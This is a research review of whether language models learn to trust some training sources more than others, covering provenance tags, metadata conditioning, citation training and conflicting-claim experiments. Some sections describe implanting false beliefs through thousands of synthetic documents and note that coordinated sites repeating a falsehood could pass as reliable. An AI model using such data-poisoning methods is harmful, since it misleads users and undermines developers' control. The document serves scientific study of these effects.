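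To take back what it had learned from a source that later proved unreliable, the learner would have to store where each claim came from, either in a separate record or in its own parameters, as researchers attempt when they train a model to name the document behind a fact. It would also have to store which conclusions it drew from each claim. Dautriche and colleagues point out that a toddler could learn from a speaker only that one animal is a "danu" and work out by elimination that the other must be a "modi". If she then decides that the speaker was wrong about "danu", she has no reason left to believe "modi" either.

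## Do language models learn in training which sources to believe?

Ordinary training can teach a language model to absorb more from one source than from another, although nothing in the training rule refers to sources. Researchers showed this in 2023 and 2024 with invented sources. The models came to favour whichever source agreed with the rest of the training text, so they favoured the truthful source only if the rest of the text was mostly right. In the most similar later test, which used a much larger model and more realistic documents, the apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference.

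### Two sources made of random letters

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the main experiment in 2023 and published it in 2024. They used an openly available Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They picked 4,000 famous people and replaced nearly all of their names with aliases made of random letters, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.

The model trained on two kinds of short document. A *definition* linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The other kind was a question and its answer, which used only the alias. One question was what xyz did, and its answer was "queen". The others were about the person's sex, nationality, region, and dates of birth and death.

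The first word of the definition, here "qwerty", is a *provenance tag*, a label for a statement's source. The researchers used one tag as a reliable source and another as an unreliable one. If a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If a definition with the unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else, perhaps someone who had lived in Britain. Both tags were random strings, so the model could not have learned beforehand which one was reliable.

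Each definition was in a separate document from the questions, so the model never processed the two together. To benefit from a definition, the model had to store the link between xyz and Cleopatra and use that link later, when it trained on a question about xyz.

| Stage | Tag | People | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | A definition of each alias and five answers that fit it |
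| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | A definition of each alias and five answers that fit someone else |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | A definition of each alias |
| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | A definition of each alias |
| 2 | Never seen before | 320 | A definition of each alias |

The remaining people served as comparisons, for example to show how well the model answered questions about an alias that had no definition.

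The second stage introduced new people and aliases but contained no questions, so treating the tags differently gave the model no advantage in training. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about each new alias and scored its answers against the definition, regardless of which tag had introduced it. The score therefore measured how far the model had internalised each definition.

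The model had far more evidence about its sources than a child gets in the naming task, where each woman gives four names. For each tag, the first stage contained 1,000 definitions and 5,000 answers, and the model went through them 20 times, for a total of 120,000 documents per source, counting repeats. But the model's evidence was less direct, because it had to infer from what it had already learned about Socrates that the answers about abc did not fit him.

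### A small difference and two awkward results

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if the reliable tag had introduced them. The gap held up across 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases and a new division of the people, though the researchers call such differences "small but significant". The model had predicted both sets of definitions equally well in training, so it had not simply attended less to the unreliable ones.

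This is the implicit meta-learning described earlier. Researchers usually produce *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, with an algorithm designed for it, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only standard training.

In the first stage, however, definitions with the unreliable tag made the model slightly worse at answering new questions about an alias than if it had seen no definition. The model had therefore partly believed a source that was wrong all one thousand times. The researchers suspect that it simply associated the alias with the wrong name because the two appeared side by side in the text. An ideal learner would have taken each of these definitions as evidence that the alias belonged to someone other than the person named.

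The other awkward result came from a more direct test, in which the researchers asked the model for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger on this test, though the model was less accurate overall. But the model did even better on definitions with the tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. If the first stage had built up trust in the reliable tag, the model should have done better with that one.

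The researchers say they are unsure why the new tag beat the reliable one. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, much as three-year-olds seem to learn more from an informant's errors than from her right answers, but that would explain only a tie between the other two tags. When the researchers trained the model on the documents from both stages together, the reliable tag came out ahead.

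### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

In the main experiment, one tag always marked correct definitions and the other always marked wrong ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then used each tag on a mix of correct and wrong definitions. When a tag gave no information about whether a definition was correct, the model ignored it and relied on whether the definition fitted the answers. As the tags became more informative, the model treated the two more differently.

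When the tags were 95% consistent, the model began to give more weight to a tag's overall reliability than to the evidence about a particular alias. It internalised wrong definitions from the reliable tag more than correct definitions from the unreliable one, although its training data included five answers about each alias that showed which definitions were wrong. Younger preschoolers made a comparable mistake when they kept choosing their own teacher after she had misnamed everything.

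The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2, but the results for T5, which has a different design, were hard to interpret. On a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect. Size may matter partly because larger models have learned more facts about famous people, and a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that a definition is wrong.

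To remove the need for such knowledge, the researchers trained a much smaller model from scratch on a task about numbers. Each definition assigned a number to an alias, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list. The effect was weak but reliable over 50 runs. When they added more questions about each alias, the model answered almost perfectly and the definitions stopped making a difference, since it could work out the number without them.

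The effect also appeared in an image-recognition network, with patterns of pixels as the tags, once each group contained at least 50 pairs of an alias and its meaning. That is much closer to the handful of examples a child gets, although the network saw each pair a great many times.

The effect also depended on word order. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, they saw the effect only if the name came last in the definition. One reason is that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, a finding known as the *reversal curse*. A model that has read "Cleopatra xyz" may be unable to name Cleopatra when asked about xyz.

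This does not explain why the effect disappeared on that test and weakened on the ordinary questions when the order was alias, name, tag. The likely reason is that a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a tag at the end comes too late to affect how the model learns the name. A child usually knows who is speaking before she hears the word, but a news article may not name its source until the last paragraph.

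The effect also varied with batch size, the number of documents the training algorithm averages over before each change to the parameters. The main experiment used batches of 256. With larger batches the effect weakened, and it nearly disappeared when a single batch contained the whole training set. The model also became worse at everything else, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Two explanations

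Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, which could both be at work. The first is *gradient alignment*. Let L_d be the model's error in predicting a definition, and L_q its error in answering a question about the same alias. The gradient ∇L_d is the direction in parameter space in which the error on the definition rises fastest, so training on the definition moves the parameters a small step η in the opposite direction. The error on the question then changes by approximately

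ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_d · ∇L_q.

If the two gradients point the same way, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition without getting better at answering the question. The proposal is that the first stage moves the model to weights where the gradients line up better for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one.

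The researchers measured this in a model that had finished the first stage but had not yet seen the second-stage definitions. The gradients of the reliable tag's definitions did align more closely with those of the matching questions. But the formula shows that internalising a definition is almost the same thing as having aligned gradients, so this measurement largely redescribes the effect and does not explain how the first stage produced the alignment.

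To explain this, the researchers cite earlier work showing that training on small random batches tends to push a model towards regions where the gradients of different batches agree, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. The batch-size results fit this explanation, but the general drop in performance could also account for them.

The other proposed mechanism is *selective retrieval*. On this account, the model stores definitions in slightly different places depending on their tags. The questions in the first stage then teach it to retrieve from the place that holds the reliable tag's definitions. New definitions with that tag are stored there too, so the model uses them more.

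The simplest version of this idea is that, when answering, the model checks which tag an alias came with. That looks unlikely, because the classifier mentioned earlier could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity, or even whether the alias had ever had a definition. The same classifier succeeded when the researchers put the alias before the tag, so the model may handle the two word orders differently.

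Which mechanism is right would matter when a source's reputation changes. If the tag affects how strongly a claim enters the parameters, later evidence that the source is unreliable would not weaken its old claims, but if the tag affects retrieval, those claims could lose weight. Researchers could test this by adapting the reversed task that psychologists gave to five-year-olds, training a model on the definitions first and only then on questions showing that one tag was wrong about other aliases.

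A third reading is that the tags acquire meanings, such as "the following is true" and "the following is false". The researchers tried a version that used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags and skipped the first stage. The model internalised the "is" statements better when asked for the name behind the alias, but not when asked for facts such as the person's country. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would account for the rest of its training data. Psychologists describe children in much the same terms, but this interpretation leaves open how the parameters produce the effect.

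### Forty checked claims instead of a thousand

A larger model needed less evidence. In an experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on text about 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news services, TechNews and BusinessNews, always disagreed about what a chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one service or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

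| How often TechNews matched the other text | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

If TechNews had been right 75% of the time, a learner who always gave the more likely answer would side with it every time, and one who chose in proportion to the probabilities would side with it 75% of the time. GPT-3 was closer to the first. Four-year-olds, who had a tenth as many claims to learn from, sided with the more accurate woman only 62% of the time when the two women had been right 75% and 25% of the time.

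But the model only had to repeat a description. Early results were inconclusive when the researchers asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable service described. The training set also contained both the claims about the 20 test chatbots and the evidence about the two services, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned TechNews's claims more strongly or only preferred them when it answered.

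### Newspapers, novels and invented newspapers

Real documents rarely begin with a code that identifies a reliable source, but they do have a style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a model learns more from some styles than from others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies with conflicting birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. One biography might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in that of a novel. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper version, but "once upon a time" in Paris in 1803 in the novel version.

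They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on five differently worded texts of each version. Then they compared the probabilities that the model gave to two short statements, s_A from style A and s_B from style B. Their preference score is the share of N such pairs in which the model found A's statement more probable:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A score of 50% means no preference.

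| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper v novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report v novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper v social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report v social media | 59.1% |
| Correct v poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper v scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media v novel | 50.2% |

This is only a leaning, since the model chose the novel's version in more than a third of cases. It also varied by type of fact, with the model preferring the newspaper's version 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% of the time for employers. The preference held, at 64.8%, when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it did not depend on the statements resembling newspaper prose. A Pythia model of similar size preferred newspapers to social media more strongly, at 77.3%, and two Chinese models tested in Chinese showed a weaker preference, at 57.2%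 and 60.1%.

These scores alone do not show that the model treats newspapers as more reliable. It learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific prose even when sources did not conflict, perhaps because such prose states facts more directly. A novel that surrounds a birth date with fairy-tale phrases may just be harder to learn from.

An experiment with invented newspapers avoids this problem. The biographies now began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of two lists, A and B. For some people, the training data also included biographies with no source, which supported A's version or B's in a fixed ratio. For the others, it included only two conflicting biographies, one from each list. When the unlabelled biographies supported A and B equally, the model favoured neither version for the second group. The larger the share that supported A, the more the model favoured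 A's version for that group.

The model could also use a number as the cue. In another version, every biography cited the same publication, and the A and B texts differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model learned to prefer the better-supported range. In the experiment with names, the preference kept growing over about ten passes through the data. As in the experiment with tags, the source had to come early. When the researchers moved the newspaper's name to the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two lists.

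Li and colleagues also changed the preference for newspaper style. When the unlabelled biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, the preference disappeared, and when they supported the novels by 9 to 1, the model preferred novels. This suggests that the original preference also came from agreement with other text, because newspapers tend to match the rest of the pretraining data more often than novels do. The researchers did not test this on pretraining itself.

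### Agreement with other text is not truth

The people in these biographies were invented, so neither version of a life could be true. One source was better only because other documents repeated its version. Likewise, the reliable random tag was the one whose definitions matched the answers elsewhere in the training data. Models that learn from text alone therefore share the weakness of Dawid and Skene's method, which treats sources that agree as accurate even if they have copied one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could give a bad source this kind of support.

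Agreement often leads a model towards the truth because errors are usually scattered. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this could happen, using a very small model. Its training data tended to group true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later represented true and false statements differently, which helped it predict what came next.

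Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch, without source labels, on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one that could have been generated. A model that only reproduced what it had seen would score 50%.

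When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8% (49.3% after adjusting for answer length), so the model had no preference for the truth. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the model did so in 90%.

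The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by applying one set of substitutions throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one only 46% to 49% of the time. The one exception to the pattern was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case the correct answer kept a modest advantage, for reasons that are unclear.

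Krestnikov also found that comparing the correct answer with only one of many possible wrong answers exaggerated a model's preference for the truth three- to fourfold. This problem does not affect the comparisons of styles in the biography experiments, because there were exactly two versions of each person's life and the model saw both equally often.

Source weighting is therefore vulnerable to sources whose mistakes are consistent with each other. Training may teach a model to discount a forum where everyone makes different mistakes, because the forum will disagree with most other text. But a network of websites that all tell the same false story could, with enough pages, come to look like the reliable source, because its pages agree with each other.

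### A larger model and more realistic documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing source weighting in a model of useful size. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents that all took one false claim for granted, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For most claims, the model then relied on the falsehood in recipes, code and rough calculations, and defended it against another model's arguments.

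They then had a model rewrite the documents to change how credible they looked. One version attributed everything to real, well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third to nobody in particular. These changes did not affect how far the trained model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but that rewriting changed much more than the text's apparent authority.

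This counts against the idea that large models routinely give more weight to a document because it cites a respected institution, but it does not overturn the earlier results. All 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. Unlike the experiments with invented newspapers and random tags, the training also gave the model no evidence that one source was more accurate than another, so the test relied on whatever trust the model had picked up in pretraining.

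The model's belief depended more on how consistently and directly the documents stated the claim, and on how plausible the model had found it beforehand. Prior plausibility explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were harder to implant, and the model abandoned them more easily under scrutiny. In this setting, the model judged a claim mostly by what it already knew and hardly at all by who was making it.

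### Signs of trust inside a model

A model that weighed text by its credibility would need some internal sign of how credible the text is. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for such a sign in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,400 personal accounts of buying or using something, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. For each *attention head*, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another, they trained a simple classifier to predict the rating from the head's activity. Each model's best classifier was right 62% to 67% of the time.

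The signal is weaker than those figures suggest. Each classifier was tested on about 280 accounts, and models of this size have up to about a thousand attention heads. If half of the accounts were trustworthy, a classifier that guessed at random would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the best of a thousand such classifiers would score close to 60% by luck. The ratings also recorded how trustworthy a story seemed to a reader, not whether its author had been right before. Yeo and colleagues looked for something closer to how children respond to a speaker who sounds sure than to how they use a speaker's record of mistakes.

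### What happens to the claim that loses

When a model trains on two incompatible claims, it can store both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models on biographies of 1,000 invented people with one conflicting detail each, such as two different universities, and of 1,000 people with no conflict. A model processes text in a series of layers, and they read off its provisional answer at each one. Up to about layer 40 of 48, GPT-2 XL grew steadily more certain, just like a model trained without conflicting biographies. Its certainty then fell as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

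The researchers could often make a model give the losing claim instead by finding the attention heads that contributed most to that claim and making their output five times stronger. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases with invented people, depending on the model, and in 48% to 78% of cases with real subjects. The rate may be lower for real subjects because they appear in many other training documents, so fewer heads support only one of the two answers.

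Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that settled conflicts between claims on any topic. Intervening on the best candidates changed far fewer answers, between 3% and 29% for real subjects. They conclude that a dedicated mechanism is unlikely, although their search was coarse. More likely, each claim has its own route to the output and the stronger one determines the answer.

The biographies in that study had no sources, so it does not show how trust in a source would affect which claim the model gives. But if the stronger route determines the answer, source weighting in training would have to strengthen the better source's claim, and the worse source's claim would still remain in the model. That fits the result with the random tags, where the model partly internalised even the definitions that were always wrong. The model might then give the better source's claim when a user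 asks a question one way and the worse source's claim when the user asks it another way.

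## What does labelling training documents with their source achieve?

If each training document starts with its web address, a language model can learn about as much from 60 billion tokens as it otherwise would from 100 billion. With a lot of extra training, a model can also learn to name the document a fact came from, although it names the wrong one more often than the right one. The experiments with real web addresses did not test whether a model comes to believe less of what unreliable sites publish.

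Developers usually collect web pages with their addresses and dates, then train on the text alone. Including the address could have three separate benefits, each of which needs its own evidence. The model might learn faster, reaching the same test scores with less text. It might become able to name the source of something it knows. It might also give less weight to poor sources, as a four-year-old does with a woman who has called a spoon a duck.

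### Faster learning

Most of the research is about speeding up training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) started from the variety of text on the web, where one page about Apple's Tim Cook may be a biography and another a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name before each page's text. They trained the model to predict only the page's text, with the name as a hint. For the last 10%, they left out the name, because people don't begin their questions to a chatbot with a web address.

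This last step, which they call a cooldown, was essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about school subjects and everyday situations. A model that never saw addresses averaged 55.7%, and one that saw addresses and then had a cooldown averaged 56.7%. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more, to match the model with the cooldown. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the improvement also appeared in models of three other sizes and with two other collections of text.

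Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what a label adds. Suppose that the training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit. Let *c* be the text so far, *x* the next token and *f* the source. Without labels, the model's prediction is an average over the possible sources:

P(x | c) = Σ P(x | c, f) P(f | c),

where the sum runs over the sources. To predict well, the model has to work out from the text itself where it comes from. For example, suppose the text so far is "Tim Cook", and the next word is "is" 60% of the time in an encyclopedia and 10% of the time on a page of jokes. A model that thinks there is a 70% chance of an encyclopedia gives "is" a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. If a label names the encyclopedia, the model can go straight to 60%.

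Labels work even when they are meaningless. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that all pages from one website shared the same code, and the average score was again 56.7%. The model therefore benefited from knowing which pages belonged together, not from what it could read in a name such as "Wikipedia". Labelling each page with a two- or three-word topic written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%.

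Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of pages are useful and give them priority, or it may organise what it learns better without learning which groups are good. Only the first would be source weighting. The scrambled addresses do not show which explanation is right, because random strings can come to signal reliability, as the experiments with random tags showed, so a model could still learn that a group of pages is poor.

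Labels also seem to help for websites with fewer than about a thousand pages. When Gao and colleagues kept only the labels for larger websites and marked all other pages "unknown", the score fell by 0.3 points to 56.4%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and each score comes from a single run.

### Answering in the manner of a source

A model trained on documents labelled with readable web addresses also responds to an address in its prompt. Gao and colleagues tested their model on common-sense questions without solved examples. It got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site helped with factual questions, and Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

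So Gao and colleagues' model had learned that different websites go with different kinds of text, and perhaps with different rates of correct answers. This is not the same as trusting some websites more than others. An actor who can play both a doctor and a quack knows how each of them talks, but we would have to ask him out of character to find out which one he believes. Gao and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would be to ask the model, without a web address in the prompt, about claims it could have read only on 4chan.

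Labels of this kind have mostly been used to control what a model writes. A 2019 model called CTRL was trained on text labelled with its web address or its section of Reddit, so that users could choose a style. Castillo and colleagues have the same aim, but point out that if a model has to guess its source from the prompt, whoever writes the prompt controls the guess, and a few Reddit-like sentences could push the model into a "Reddit mode". Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives labels through a separate channel that the text cannot change. It stayed under control when given adversarial prompts that defeated the usual methods of steering similar models. However, its 844 labels describe what a passage contains, not who wrote it.

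### Which labels speed up learning

Two papers from the Swiss university EPFL seem to report conflicting results on quality labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled 90% of the pages and left the rest unlabelled throughout training, so they did not need a cooldown. The model trained with full web addresses as labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's final score. Labels rating a page's quality made no difference, nor did labels for its topic and format.

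The speed-up appeared only when the prompt contained five solved examples. With the question alone, the labelled and unlabelled models scored 46.9% and 46.7%. Based on the formula above, the likely reason is that the model has learned to answer differently depending on where the text comes from, and without a label it has to infer the source from the prompt. Five examples give it more evidence about the source than one short question does.

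The same group changed the quality labels in November. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that the new labels did speed up learning, by about as much as web addresses did. Both papers used scores from the same program, which rates how educational a page is from 0 to 5. In May the researchers rounded the scores to whole numbers. The collection contained only pages whose scores rounded to at least 3, so every page had one of three labels. In November they multiplied the scores by ten and dropped the decimals, which gave labels from 25 to 50. The table gives the average score on nine tests, with five solved examples in each prompt.

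| Label in front of each page | Possible labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | 26 | 47.3% |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in a model's own words | No limit | 47.3% |
| Full web address | One for each page | 47.7% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same on every page | 1 | 47.1% |

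The November paper concludes that labels help only if they are fine-grained. Within each kind of label, the finer version did do better, but the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. In the last row, five new tokens recovered part of the gain even though they were identical on every page and so carried no information about any of them. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text that followed. The model had apparently learned something about quality without labels and used the tokens to keep track of it.

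Part of the benefit of a web address also has little to do with the source, because the end of an address often sums up the page. A Wikipedia address, for example, ends with the article's title. Using only the name of the website gave an average score of 47.2%, about halfway between no label and the full address. A model given two useful labels, the address and the two-digit quality score, learned faster early on but finished at about the same level as the unlabelled model.

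These labels might help a model judge sources in one respect. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict a page's quality from the models' internal activity, and these did better on models trained with addresses or two-digit scores than on the model trained without labels. But "quality" here means an automatic rating of how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised lesson about a false theory could score highly.

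Gao and colleagues' exact method failed in the May study, where a model trained with addresses and then a cooldown scored 46.7%, the same as the unlabelled one. The researchers suggest that differences in training text, models or test software may be responsible. The two groups agree that addresses speed up learning but disagree on how best to use them. Both tested models far smaller than today's leading ones.

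### When two answers are both true

The last section described models that stored both versions of a biography after training on two that conflicted. A source label could help a model choose between two stored answers if each is right somewhere. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia or Japan, and a model that always answers September may well have stored the other answers too.

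Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers differed between two countries, naming each country in turn. A model succeeded on a question only if it favoured the right answer for both countries. A model with 1 billion parameters succeeded on 7.8% of the questions when trained with labels and 6.0% without them. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%.

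The labels helped, but making the model larger helped far more, and even the best model failed on three questions out of four. The labelled models also needed fewer training tokens to learn to predict news text. The study did not measure trust. An Australian newspaper and an American one are equally reliable about the school year in their own countries, so a model that picks the right one is not treating the other as less reliable.

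### Naming the document behind a fact

In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues tried to give language models a memory for sources, which children need in order to doubt words they have already learned. Their method, source-aware training, first trains the model on documents that each contain a unique identifier. It then trains the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that end in the identifier of the supporting document. The researchers test the model on questions about the other half, which it has read but not been trained to cite.

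The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied or worked. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and tried putting the identifier in several places.

| Position of the identifier | Could the model cite documents it had not practised on? |
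|---|---|
| Once, at the beginning | Poorly, and it also answered questions less well |
| Once, at the end | Poorly |
| After every sentence | Yes |
| Once, at the end, and the model recites the rest of the document before citing it | Yes |

An identifier at the end of a document fails because the model learns to produce it after reading the whole document, but has only a single fact to work from when it answers a question. Repeating the identifier after every sentence ties it to each fact, but adds about 80% more tokens to the training text and makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Having the model recite the rest of the document before it gives the identifier avoids both problems but makes every answer longer.

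With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. The first document it named was the right one for 47.3% of these correct answers, compared with 39.8% when the identifiers were random digits. Questions about two people with the same surname produced almost entirely different lists of likely documents, so the model was not just guessing from the surname.

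The method also needed several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the same facts across different documents helped the model answer more questions correctly but did not improve its citations. Varying the order presumably stops the model from tying the identifier to one sequence of words.

Real documents are longer and less uniform, and this simple method does not work well on them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using each document's title as its identifier. When they put the title at the end of each document, only 2.4% of the model's citations were correct for questions about the scientific papers, and the same for the invented documents. Putting the title after each fact, as Khalifa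 and colleagues had done, gave 2.5% for both.

They then had other models restate the facts in many forms. Some of the new text consisted of questions about a named document, and some combined several documents into one answer with citations. The new text had seven times as many tokens as the original collection. The share of correct citations rose to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the invented documents. These figures may be slightly low, because the test accepted only one document for each answer, although another might also have supported it.

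Both the rewording and the practice in citing mattered. When the model only read the same documents more times, it got much better at naming a document after seeing its full text (from 27% to 75%), but slightly worse at naming the source of its own answers (from 7.8% to 6.0%). Rewording without practice also worked less well than the two together. Citations were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the original amount, so better results may mostly require adding more text.

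A larger model does not learn to cite by itself. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered far more questions correctly than the 7-billion-parameter model, but it gave no correct citations for the scientific papers. On the Wikipedia questions, 23% of its citations were correct. Those are easier to cite because an article's title is usually what the question is about.

Naming a source helps people check an answer, but it is only a first step towards weighing sources, because neither study told the model that a document was unreliable and then tested whether it dropped the document's claims. Khalifa and colleagues also suggest saving money by applying the method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would make sense for giving readers good references, but a model that could not name its poor sources would be unable to discard what it had learned from them.

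### Giving useful text more weight

The clearest evidence that a label can change how much a model learns from a text comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, April 2024), published before researchers had tried real addresses on this scale. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details, so they could calculate how many bits of information each biography contained. A model trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

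They then mixed in junk. One-eighth of the training text still described the original people, and each fact about them still appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared. The model stored as little as one-twentieth of the useful information it would have stored without the junk.

When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the loss was only twofold, so the same model would have stored about 50 million bits. With 300 repetitions of each fact instead of 100, the model stored the marked facts as well as it had with 100 repetitions and no junk. It learned from the text alone that whatever followed the token was worth storing. Longer training also reduced the loss without any marker, to threefold after 300 repetitions of each fact and 1.3-fold after 1,000.

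This is source weighting in the sense that the model learns more from one source than from another. But the junk consisted of the same kind of biography as the useful text. It was not false, and neither kind contradicted anything. The two differed only in how often their facts were repeated, and learning a fact that appears once in a hundred million biographies does little to improve a model's predictions. In another version, the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people and did no harm, because the model can easily store that few facts, whether or not they are true.

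The model therefore learned from the marker to favour text whose facts would recur. In the earlier experiments, the reliable random tag instead marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training text. Repetition and agreement are both only rough guides to truth.

Allen-Zhu and Li expected that putting website names in front of real pages would have a similar benefit, and Gao and colleagues' later results are consistent with this. But real websites do not divide neatly into useful text and junk, and the gains with real addresses are much smaller than a reduction from a 20-fold loss to a 2-fold loss.

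### Labels that warn

A label could warn a model about a poor source so that the model believes it less. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tried this for harmful text, inserting a special warning token at random positions in passages that looked unsafe, up to 5% of each passage's length. The model could then learn from a passage while also learning to recognise it as unsafe. When the model was writing, a separate procedure steered it away from continuations in which the warning token was becoming likely. This helps to control what a model says, but whether a passage is harmful does not determine whether it is true.

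No pretraining study described here planted a source that kept making false claims and then tested whether the model treated them as true. The closest test is one of Gao and colleagues' ten, which checks whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. Their labelled model scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for the unlabelled model. This is encouraging, but with at most 1,000 questions, a gap of three points could be due to chance. An unlabelled model trained on more text scored 37.8%, so the improvement may come from faster learning rather than from giving less weight to the sites that spread the misconceptions.

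The most direct evidence, from fine-tuning, is discouraging. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of their synthetic documents saying that the contents were false, but training on the documents still implanted the claims. The notices reduced the model's belief only in egregious falsehoods, which it already had good reason to doubt. Three-year-olds similarly kept trusting a puppet after an adult had called it a liar.

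They also put the same uninformative tag in front of every synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. The steps reduced this, but the model still treated the claim as true when the subject came up.

A direct test would combine the random-tag experiments with ordinary pretraining. Researchers could add pages from several invented websites to the training text, label every page with its address, and have some of the websites make claims that the rest of the text contradicts. They would then ask the model, without any address in the prompt, about other claims from the same websites that the rest of the text neither confirms nor denies. Comparing its answers with those of a second model, trained on the same pages without labels, would separate the effect of the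 addresses from that of the websites' style.

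## Can a model judge a source from a short record in its prompt?

Given a list of two sources' past successes and failures, most large language models can identify which source did better. Whether they then give that source more weight depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to such a record in one experiment and had almost no response in another.

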